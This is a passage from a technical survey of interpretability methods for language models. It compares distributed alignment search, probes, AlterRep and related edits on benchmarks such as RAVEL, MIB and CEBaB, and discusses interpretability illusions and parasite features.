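The hypotheses predict different answers for the same swap. Suppose the base has the amount $0.50 and the range $2 to $6, and the source has $4 and the range $1 to $5. Under the first hypothesis, the swap carries over the fact that the source amount exceeds its lower limit. Since $0.50 is below the base's upper limit of $6, the answer should become "Yes". Under the last hypothesis, the swap carries over the range $1 to $5, and the answer should stay "No" because $0.50 is outside that range.

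The first two hypotheses fit much better than the other two, and they are compatible because the second contains the first. Their high scores were concentrated at particular places, with the results of the comparisons appearing around layer 10, shortly after the amount, and later at the last token. Successful alignments needed only about 5% to 10% of the hidden state for each variable.

A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million entries, so Wu and colleagues checked whether theirs had overfitted the training examples. They trained one rotation with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it with $2.51 to $5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 in training and 0.95 in the test. When they added irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", the highest IIA was 0.83. With the new answer words, scores dropped in the top layers at the last token, where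 Alpaca was presumably already computing which word to output. These tests are better evidence than the original scores, because a subspace that only pushed the output towards "Yes" would be unlikely to pass them.

Learning the number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that a suitable subspace exists. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using Boundless DAS to search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swaps gave the exact predicted answer on only 1 of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) in one version and 8 of 64 (12.5%) in the other. The models may not store the carry as a separate variable at that site, but training the rotation used only 1,024 pairs, which is very few for its size.

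Wu and colleagues draw a similar lesson about failures in general, since DAS can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, and researchers can test only the high-level models they think of. An IIA of 1 is more informative because it shows that the high-level model describes the network correctly on the swaps tested, although another description may also fit, as with entailment and word identity. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that swaps test only values that real inputs produce. Passing them therefore establishes interchange abstraction, which is weaker than constructive abstraction because the latter requires a match on all possible values.

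### Interpreting an IIA below 1

Interpreting an intermediate score requires comparing it with at least two others, the score of a random rotation and the network's accuracy on the task. In Alpaca, a random rotation already scored 0.60 for two of the hypotheses. If the high-level model always answers correctly and the network doesn't, even the right hypothesis will usually score below 1. IIA can still exceed the network's task accuracy. The best IIA in Alpaca was 0.90, while its task accuracy was 0.85, and Wu and colleagues suggest that some swaps put the network into a better state than it reached by itself.

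On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the highest IIA for the two-limit hypothesis was still 0.71. The pattern across layers and positions was similar to the original one, with a correlation of 0.84. Alpaca may therefore make the same comparisons on these inputs and go wrong at a later step.

Even with these reference points, an average doesn't show which inputs a hypothesis holds for. To assign different high-level models to different inputs, Pîslar and colleagues first compute the result of every swap under each model. A greedy algorithm then finds the largest group of inputs on which some model reaches a chosen IIA, assigns the group to that model, and repeats with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit no other model go to a trivial one, such as X + Y + Z in the addition task.

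The trivial model nearly always succeeds, so a combination can reach a perfect IIA by assigning every input to it. To expose this, Pîslar and colleagues also report a combination's *strength*, the share of inputs assigned to a model with some internal structure. In their logic task, a second combination raised the strength from 75% to 88% with perfect IIA. When they required an IIA of only 0.8, single models and combinations could both cover all the inputs. Combining models is therefore useful mainly when the required accuracy is high. It also gives the researcher more freedom to fit the results, particularly with only 64 possible inputs.

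Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep a single high-level model and look for the inputs on which it holds. They draw a graph that links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and search it for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to each group.

One of their tests used a version of GPT-2 trained to compute "(p and q) or r". DAS found an early site whose subspace seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. But "p and q" was false for most inputs in the group where this worked, which makes the final answer equal to r. The site therefore seemed to hold an accurate encoding of r alone, rather than a noisy encoding of the final answer. That would also explain the score. If p, q and r are each true half the time, a site that holds only r gives the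 predicted final answer on about 81% of random swaps.

The remaining inputs also formed a group with high IIA, but this is weaker evidence because "p and q" is true for all of them. The answer is therefore always "true", and a swap that did nothing would pass. Swaps between the two groups often failed, and this more useful evidence led Li and colleagues to add "p and q" as a separate variable. DAS then located that variable almost perfectly at another position.

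In a second test, Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements about different people and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's place in the list. Only 24% of all pairs had a link. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for those in the middle. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which IIA was 98%. This test swapped whole vectors, so the approach doesn't depend on DAS.

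The third test used a subspace for the language spoken in a city, trained to leave other facts about the city unchanged. Its IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%. The method found groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But under the hypothesis, a swap between two cities with the same language should change nothing, so a subspace with no influence on language would score just as well. Swaps between cities with different languages could have shown such an influence, but they mostly failed.

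## Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Either a probe or DAS can supply the direction for the same swap, and either AlterRep or a gradient edit can set the same hidden state to "plural". Several studies have compared such alternatives on shared tasks, and their rankings of the methods depend heavily on how they measure success. Some score the network's output after the edit, others use a separate probe to read the edited state, and one checks estimated effects against the effects of rewriting the text.

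### One direction for each grammar task

Arora and colleagues compared methods that differ only in how they choose the subspace to intervene on. In all 29 of their tasks, that subspace is a single direction, and the intervention swaps the source's value along it into the base at one layer and position. They used nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted each direction on 400 examples and tested it on 100 others.

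Success means making the source's word more likely than the base's. If y_b and y_s are the words that fit the base b and the source s, and P* is the model's probability after the swap, the score is the log odds-ratio

log [ P(y_b | b) / P(y_s | b) × P*(y_s | b, s) / P*(y_b | b, s) ]

A swap with no effect scores 0. If "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is nine times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is log 81, or about 4.4. The overall score takes the best position in each layer and averages over the layers. These are the results for Pythia-1b:

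| How the direction is chosen | Log odds-ratio | After subtracting a control task |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Line between two clusters (k-means) | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The control task keeps the inputs but makes the expected words arbitrary. In one task, "John walked because" should lead to "he" and "Jane walked because" to "she". The control replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". The model is unlikely to connect these names with those words, so a method that does well on the control does so because the method itself is flexible. When each method's control score is subtracted from its score on the original task, DAS falls behind the probe.

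The order reverses because only DAS trains on the model's outputs. For the control task, it learns a new direction that makes "dog" or "give" more likely, and subtracting this effect removes about two thirds of its score. The probe learns only which inputs belong to which class. The classes are the same in both tasks, so the probe's direction is too, and its effect on "dog" and "give" is accidental. Its score rises a little because the best position is chosen after the subtraction, which favours positions where the accidental effect was negative.

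The halfway direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz identified helps explain how a swap can produce "dog" at all. Let δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let g be the gradient of the log odds of the two output words. To first order, a swap along the direction halfway between δ and g changes the log odds by

½ |δ| |g| (1 + cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. For arbitrary words, δ and g should be roughly perpendicular, so cos θ is about 0 and swapping the whole vector does almost nothing. The halfway direction still has an effect of ½ |δ| |g|, because it turns part of the real difference between the inputs into a push towards the arbitrary word.

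By the same calculation, the subtraction penalizes DAS heavily. If the output is equally sensitive to both pairs of words, DAS keeps ½ |δ| |g| cos θ after the subtraction, while a swap along δ keeps twice as much, |δ| |g| cos θ. A probe with a direction close to δ could therefore score higher than DAS even if DAS had found the encoding that the network uses. This first-order calculation is only a rough guide. Still, the reversal is good evidence that much of DAS's lead comes from training on outputs, and weaker evidence that the probe's direction describes the network better.

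The reversal also depends on model size. DAS had the higher raw score in every model. After the subtraction, it was slightly ahead of the probe in the three smallest models and behind in the other six. The gap was widest at 2.8 billion parameters, where DAS scored 2.57 and the probe 4.15. For those six models, Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes with different settings, which may account for some of the change.

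Linear discriminant analysis barely beats a random direction, even though it uses the class labels. It multiplies the difference between the class averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives large weights to directions along which the states hardly vary. This probably explains the poor result, since Emneby and colleagues found the same problem in probes without a penalty on large weights. The choice among label-based methods can therefore matter as much as the choice between a probe and DAS.

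DAS and the probe agreed more closely on where the information is. Arora and colleagues traced two of the tasks through Pythia-1b. In one, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", while the same sentence starting with "The" calls for "some". The information about the first word moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. DAS had larger effects throughout, but the two methods largely agreed on which positions mattered at each layer.

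This agreement has some value as evidence because the probe had no access to the output words. But the methods would partly agree anyway, because no direction can have an effect at a position where the two inputs produce the same state or where later layers no longer use the state. DAS also had effects in a newly initialised Pythia-1b, which had learned nothing about "any" and "some".

### Two directions for sentiment

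If DAS mainly learned to push particular output words, its advantage should shrink when the answer uses different words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) provide a test of this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They too varied only the direction of a swap, fitting it to adjectives in template film reviews that the model completes with words such as "great" or "terrible". They then tested it on templates with new adjectives and on 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the model has to answer "Positive" or "Negative".

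In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the DAS direction and the direction of a logistic-regression probe were about 29 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.87), while a random direction was nearly perpendicular to both. The two directions also sorted ordinary words about equally well. For the words with the most extreme values along each direction, GPT-4's labels matched the probe's direction on 89% and the DAS direction on 86%.

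The effects of swapping, measured in Pythia-1.4b, were less alike. The table gives the average change in the difference between the two answers' scores, as a percentage of the full difference between the inputs, and the share of cases in which the preferred answer flipped:

| Direction | Templates: average change | Templates: flipped | Real reviews: average change | Real reviews: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
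| DAS | 109.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Probe | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

DAS still did best on real reviews with new answer words, so it had learned more than to push the output towards "great" or "terrible". Adding dimensions did not help, as DAS flipped 49.0% of the real reviews with two dimensions but only 39.4% with three. This suggests that the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the templates.

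Counting flips exaggerates the gap between the methods. On the real reviews, DAS had about 1.5 times the probe's average effect but flipped more than three times as many answers. If both inputs favour their own answers about equally strongly, a swap flips the answer once it covers half the distance between them. The DAS swaps covered 47% of that distance on average, and about half of them reached the halfway point. The probe's swaps covered 31% on average, and most didn't reach it.

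We would also expect a factor of roughly 1.5 from an angle of 29 degrees. Suppose the probe's direction is close to δ and the DAS direction lies halfway between δ and g. Then θ is about 59 degrees, and the DAS swap should have ½(1 + 1/cos θ), or about 1.47, times the effect of the probe's. The observed ratios were 1.54 on the templates and 1.53 on the reviews. The match may be partly luck, since the angle comes from GPT-2 small and the effects from Pythia-1.4b. But the calculation shows that two methods can find nearly the same direction and still produce quite different effects.

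Each direction may capture only part of how a model encodes sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for variation beyond a shared direction by changing a text's sentiment and usage while keeping the event it describes the same.

### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

The tests so far reward a swap for changing the output but don't penalise it for carrying over other information. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that penalty. Its benchmark contains cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

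Suppose a method has found a subspace for the continent. The researchers take its value from "Tokyo is a large city" and insert it into "Paris is in the continent of", which the model should now complete with "Asia". They also insert it into "People in Paris speak", which the model should still complete with "French". A method's score is the average of the percentage of swaps that change the target attribute as intended and the percentage that leave the other attributes unchanged. The value always comes from a source input, so the methods differ only in the subspace they use, including its size.

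The probe in this comparison is an adversarial one. Training alternates between a linear classifier, which predicts the attribute from the hidden state, and a search for the subspace whose deletion hurts the classifier most. This makes it harder to miss a redundant copy that a linear classifier can read. Multi-task DAS is a new version of DAS that trains on both halves of the test:

L = L_change + average of L_keep over the other attributes

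L_change is the usual DAS loss, with the source's value as the label. L_keep uses prompts about another attribute, with the base's original value as the label.

These are the scores for Llama-2-7B at the last token of the entity's name, in the best layer for each method. One test used entities that were not in the training set, and the other used new prompts about the training entities.

| What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompts |
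|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| The adversarial probe's subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons selected by their effect on outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network, trained without labels, that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Here, a linear classifier then selected the features related to each attribute.

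An edit that does nothing would score about 50 on prompts that the model answers correctly, because it would never change the target attribute and never disturb the others. The probe's subspace did no better than that overall, and multi-task DAS scored only 10 to 16 points higher. DAS again had the advantage of being trained on the behaviour that the test scores, whereas the probe was trained only on attribute labels. But a subspace that merely pushed the model towards "Asia" would tend to disturb the answers to other questions too, so RAVEL guards against some of the flexibility that the control tasks exposed.

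All five methods trained on attribute labels or outputs, including the probe, had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent were separable. The difficulty with country and language is expected because a country largely determines the language. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related in the world, but both answers are numbers of the same kind. Because the probe and DAS learn from different information, their shared difficulty probably reflects how Llama-2-7B stores these attributes. The attributes become easier to separate in later layers. For the country subspace from multi-task DAS, the share of other attributes left intact rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

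Mueller and colleagues included the country, continent and language of cities in MIB, their 2025 benchmark, and tested newer models. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change and half about another, so an edit without any effect would again score about 50. MIB then served as the basis of a shared task, an open competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team entered the part on locating variables, with two extensions of DAS. The table gives the scores of both rounds for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

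| What the swap replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| A DAS subspace | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with a small MLP in training | 83 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear function | 84 | 70 | 72 |

DAS did best in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which they don't find surprising because it was the only method that learned its features from the high-level model. The benchmark has no probe baseline, so it doesn't directly compare DAS with probes, but it does show when choosing a subspace matters. On multiple-choice science questions in Gemma-2-2B, swapping the whole vector in the best layer transferred the final answer every time, compared with 94% for DAS. But when the swap had to transfer the answer's position in the list without changing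 the letters, DAS succeeded 88% of the time and the whole-vector swap 74%.

The two extensions of DAS show that a higher score is hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods may locate variables that the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls. On the city attributes, the version without the MLP did as well as the more flexible one, so the gain there did not depend on the MLP. A control with arbitrary answers, like the one with "dog" and "give", would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the training.

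### Edits graded by other probes

The main comparisons of target-setting edits use a different standard of success. Canby and colleagues edited the number of the subject in BERT and used separate validation probes to read the result. Their study compares whole editing methods, so the subspace and the inserted value usually vary together. Besides completeness (how fully the edit installs the target value) and selectivity (how well the other noun's number survives), they report reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, C and S:

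R = 2CS / (C + S)

In BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength, the scores were:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient edits through a nonlinear probe (three versions) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Deletion by iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Deletion by an adversarial linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

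AlterRep and iterative nullspace projection used the same classifiers in this study, so the difference in their results comes mainly from what each method does with the directions. Reversing the components completely flipped the validation probe's reading, while deleting them left much of the original reading intact. The comparison is somewhat unfair to deletion, because a complete deletion should make the probe's output uncertain, but the probe was trained only on states with a number.

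All the gradient edits were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in the earlier layers, where a linear edit would miss part of the encoding. Their evidence for this comes only from probes, since they measured the effect on BERT's verbs only in the last layer. Hao's linear edits in earlier layers did change BERT's verbs, so an edit with a low reliability score there can still affect behaviour.

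In the last layer, the probe scores and the behaviour mostly agreed, with more reliable edits generally having larger effects. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before any edit, but almost never after AlterRep at most of the strengths tried. Gradient edits were an exception, because they could lower accuracy as much as AlterRep, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. A researcher who looked only at the verbs would have preferred those stronger edits, although they disturbed the other noun's number more.

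Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to the last layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Their own method sets a target without using a probe. It follows the gradient of the difference between two output scores, such as score("are") − score("is"). In the last layer this gradient is always w_are − w_is, the difference between the two words' output weights. With their settings of 30 steps of size 1, the edit becomes

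h̃ = h + 30(w_are − w_is)

Such an edit raises "are" relative to "is" by construction, so we can test it independently with a probe but not with the output. AlterRep uses a probe to make the edit, so the output is the more independent test.

On sentences from Wikipedia, the scores were:

| Edit | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
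|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the output weights | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Single-step gradient edit through a probe | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The output-based edit was the most reliable in both models, mainly because it disturbed the other noun less. In Llama, AlterRep was more reliable than the gradient edit, as it had been in the last layers of BERT. The gradient edit scored higher than AlterRep in Pythia, but that result is misleading. Its completeness was 0.44, which means that the validation probe, on average, still leaned towards the original number. An edit that changes little scores well on preserving everything else, and the harmonic mean only partly corrected for this.

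Khorasani and colleagues also reused tasks from CausalGym, but measured selectivity more roughly, by whether a method preserved the kind of preposition near the end of the text. One task used texts like "John walked because", which has no preposition, and every method scored a perfect 1.00 for selectivity on it.

The scores on these tasks are not comparable with those of Arora and colleagues. AlterRep's completeness on the pronoun task in Llama was 1.00, meaning that a probe applied to the edited state predicted the opposite gender. Khorasani and colleagues evaluated the edits only with probes, so this score doesn't show whether the model changed "he" to "she". Canby and colleagues measured behaviour too, but did not include swaps in their comparison. A direct comparison of AlterRep with DAS would require running both on the same model and tasks, and reporting the model's output and the probes'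 readings for each method.

### Checking estimates against rewritten texts

Researchers can also change the property in the text itself and check whether an internal edit would have predicted the result. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and had people rewrite them to change only one aspect (food, service, noise or ambiance). For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and gave it an overall rating.

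The test uses models that predict the overall rating. For a review x and its rewritten version x′, the actual effect is the change in the model's output, N(x′) − N(x). A method's error is the average distance between this effect and the effect it estimates. The methods differ in their whole approach to estimation, and some don't use hidden states at all. A method does well by estimating the size of the effect accurately, so an edit that changes the output too much would score poorly here but well on the log odds-ratio of Arora and colleagues.

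Most methods could not beat a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output on that review. This replaces the rewritten text with an imperfect match, much as a researcher without a minimal pair might choose an approximate source input.

This result has limited bearing on probe counterfactuals. The only method in the study that uses a probe to edit hidden states is iterative nullspace projection, which can delete an aspect but cannot set it to a value. Its estimate for a review is therefore the same whether the rewritten version calls the lobster terrible or doesn't mention it, although these changes affect the rating differently. Abraham and colleagues also note that the method does not control for other aspects that tend to occur with the one it deletes. AlterRep would avoid the first problem but not the second.

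### Agreements and divergences

The studies agree more often about where a network holds information than about how strongly an edit affects it. The causes in the last column are the most likely explanations, but few of the studies tested them directly.

| Comparison | Result | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| DAS and a probe on the positions that matter in two grammar tasks (Arora and colleagues) | Largely agree | Both can only have an effect where the inputs' states differ and later layers read them |
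| DAS and a probe on the size of the effect in 29 grammar tasks (Arora and colleagues) | Diverge, and the order reverses in larger models after subtracting the control | DAS trains on the output words |
| DAS and a probe on sentiment (Tigges and colleagues) | Similar directions, different effects | DAS leans towards the direction to which the output responds, and counting flips magnifies the gap |
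| DAS and a probe on changing one attribute alone (Huang and colleagues) | Diverge, with DAS ahead | DAS trains on the behaviour that the benchmark scores |
| Supervised methods on which attributes are hard to separate (Huang and colleagues) | Agree | The model stores those attributes together |
| AlterRep and deletion with the same classifiers (Canby and colleagues) | Diverge, with AlterRep more reliable | Real inputs provide no example of a state without number |
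| AlterRep and gradient edits in BERT (Canby and colleagues) | Diverge, with the order depending on the layer | Earlier layers may encode number less linearly |
| AlterRep and an output-based edit in the last layer (Khorasani and colleagues) | Both install the target, but AlterRep disturbs more | The editing probe picks up correlated properties |
| Deletion and rewritten reviews (Abraham and colleagues) | Test different changes | Deletion removes an aspect, while rewriting usually gives it a new value |

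## When a subspace swap misleads

A swap along a learned direction can change a network's answer even if the network never uses the property the researcher meant to swap. This can happen in case B of the two-number network, where plural inputs give (−1, 3) and singular inputs give (−1, −3). The network reads only the first number, a, so it always answers "singular".

Suppose a researcher swaps along the 45-degree direction between the two axes, from a plural source into a singular base. The two states differ by (0, 6). The part of this difference along that direction is (3, 3), and adding it to (−1, −3) gives (2, 0). Now a is positive, so the network answers "plural".

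| Edit to the singular state (−1, −3) | Edited state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap along the 45-degree direction | (2, 0) | "plural" |
| Whole-vector swap | (−1, 3) | "singular" |
| Probe edit of b | (−1, 3) | "singular" |

The whole-vector swap and the probe edit both correctly show no effect. The probe uses only b because a never varies and so can't help predict number. DAS instead moves its direction towards a, which the answers depend on. Any direction between about 10 and 80 degrees flips the answer, and 45 degrees has the largest effect. This is the halfway direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz identified, in the extreme case where the inputs differ in a direction perpendicular to the one that affects the output.

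IIA may not expose the problem. If the high-level model answers with the subject's number, every 45-degree swap between inputs of different number gives the predicted answer, so a test set of only such pairs yields an IIA of 1. A swap between two plural inputs fails because it leaves the state at (−1, 3), where the network answers "singular" although the high-level model predicts "plural".

### Disconnected and dormant directions

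*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this problem an interpretability illusion. It requires a *disconnected* direction, which distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a *dormant* direction, which could change the output but hardly varies between the inputs. In Case B, b is the disconnected direction and a is the dormant one. A swap along an equal mixture of the two takes the difference between the inputs along b and adds half of it along a.

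Their main example is GPT-2 small, which can complete texts like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and seemed to contribute little. It has 3,072 internal activations but adds only a 768-dimensional vector to the hidden state, so its activations can change along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting its output.

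Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for information about the names' positions in the MLP's internal activations and in the hidden state after layer 8. They swapped the subspaces it found between texts that introduce the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original, and how many answers flipped. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

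| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

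In the MLP, the DAS direction had a clear effect, although swapping all the activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. In the hidden state, the DAS direction and the whole vector both reversed the preference, and removing the disconnected part made little difference. That direction was also close to the one the later heads' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. DAS can therefore find both a direction that the model uses and one that it doesn't use, even on the same task.

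Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test texts had new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned. They argue that one probably exists in any MLP between two parts of a network that communicate through the hidden state, because the MLP's activations vary with the information being communicated and some combination of them can push the output in the required way. It would be surprising if every one of these MLPs took part in the task.

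Another interpretation is that the MLP contains two subspaces that carry the position of the names and cancel each other out. Case B also fits this description. A swap along the 45-degree direction raises a by 3, a swap along the direction perpendicular to it lowers a by 3, and a whole-vector swap does both. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation that would exclude this interpretation. They find it less plausible because strong features would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers.

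### Directions that later layers ignore

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. Hidden states vary with the input, and nothing confines this variation to directions that later layers use. A direction that describes the network well may therefore have a large disconnected part.

Case A supports this argument. Its plural and singular states differ by (2, 6), and 90% of the squared length of that difference lies along b, which the network ignores. But a swap along the direction of the difference turns the singular state into exactly the state that plural inputs produce, and the network does use number. Case B differs because the whole-vector swap has no effect, so the 45-degree swap must have created the effect it shows.

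Wu and colleagues also use a toy network from the original paper to argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so its output is x. The third entry carries x to the output, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the third entry gives the output 5. Swapping along an equal mixture of the first two entries gives the state (3, 2, 1), which also produces the output 5.

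In the reply's calculation, removing the disconnected part from the direction of the third entry reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone considers faithful. But the output is 1.8 only if the remaining vector is left shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before swapping along it, and the output is then 5. The same calculation also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both remainders point along it. The test therefore accepts both directions and fails to distinguish them, but not in the way the reply describes.

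Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this toy network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction act as the third entry. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. They consider this a worse way to divide up the model, because attention heads and MLPs tend to have different functions.

The two groups also disagree about how much the GPT-2 experiment shows. The swap in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task about 92% of the time, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They add that the log odds can halve without changing the answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. GPT-2's actual odds were much higher than in this example. It initially gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong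 one, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds would lower that ratio to about 6. The swap clearly had an effect, but rarely one large enough to change the answer.

The groups agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the same task and got an IIA of about 70% in the hidden state after layer 8 but only 4% in the MLP. The hidden state entering that layer scored about 11% and the layer's attention output about 48%, so most of the information seems to arrive through attention.

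Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, so that a swap made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A direction trained on one pair may not work for any other. The high-level model this implies is also trivial, since it only returns the source's answer. So the experiment doesn't show that DAS would find a misleading direction if trained properly on many facts, though it does show that swapping along a direction can change an answer when swapping all of an MLP's activations has almost no effect.

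### Parasite features

In the original illusion, one direction has no effect and the other hardly varies. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that neither condition is necessary. The problem they describe arises with any *discriminative direction*, which separates inputs by some property, and any *steering direction*, which controls some output. The network may use both, but for unrelated purposes. If an alignment map joins them, a swap makes the property appear to control the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

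Their maps are slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. A one-dimensional swap with a rotation measures the difference between the source and base along one direction and adds it back along the same direction. An invertible linear map can use two different directions:

h̃ = h_b + (r · h_s − r · h_b) w

It reads along r and writes along w, requiring only that r · w = 1. In Case B, reading b with r = (0, 1) and writing along w = (1, 1) turns the singular state (−1, −3) into (5, 3). A larger first entry in w would increase a even more.

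Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

- Steering: hidden states far enough to one side along the steering direction always produce one output, and states far enough to the other side always produce the other.
- Discrimination: a gap along the discriminative direction separates the two classes of input.
- Separation: the two directions are not parallel, and the gap between the classes is large enough compared with the spread within each class.

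The last condition is necessary because the map amplifies all differences by the same factor. That factor must be large enough for a swap between classes to carry every state across the steering threshold, including the one that starts furthest away, but small enough that a swap within a class carries none across. A similar result can be proved for rotations, which can't amplify a difference, under stricter conditions. The classes must be further apart along the discriminative direction than the states extend along the steering direction. Case B meets this requirement because b is 3 away from zero and a is only 1 away.

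The proof also requires the network's original answers to match those of the high-level model. Swapping an input into itself leaves the network's answer unchanged, so no map can correct a mismatch on that input. The swap between two plural inputs failed in Case B for the same reason.

#### Gender and verb number

The first experiment used a rule that no English speaker follows. The verb is singular after a masculine subject ("The man next to the counter is") and plural after a feminine one ("The woman next to the counter are"). Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule. Using 400 pairs of inputs, Sutter and colleagues nevertheless trained a map that let the subject's gender control the verb's number, and it also worked on 50 new pairs. The map rotates the hidden state, applies a linear transformation to two of its coordinates, and then swaps one of them.

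For pairs with subjects of the same gender, the training required only that the swap not change the verb's probabilities. It did not require a plural verb whenever both subjects were feminine, although the rule does. The experiment therefore shows that gender can be made to influence the verb, but not that Pythia-1b matches the rule on every swap.

Ordinary rotations had smaller but still noticeable effects in Pythia-1b. In GPT-2 medium, their effect was about as large as that of the richer maps, with a log odds-ratio of 2.53 in the best layer compared with 2.46. In Qwen2-1.5B, the richer maps had a larger effect, 2.83 compared with 2.03. Restricting the map to rotations reduces the problem in some models but doesn't remove it.

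#### Carrying the one

No researcher would propose the gender rule as an explanation of a language model, so this parasite is harmless. The second experiment uses a more plausible variable, the carry in addition. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Mueller and colleagues included this variable in MIB. If the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, swapping its carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

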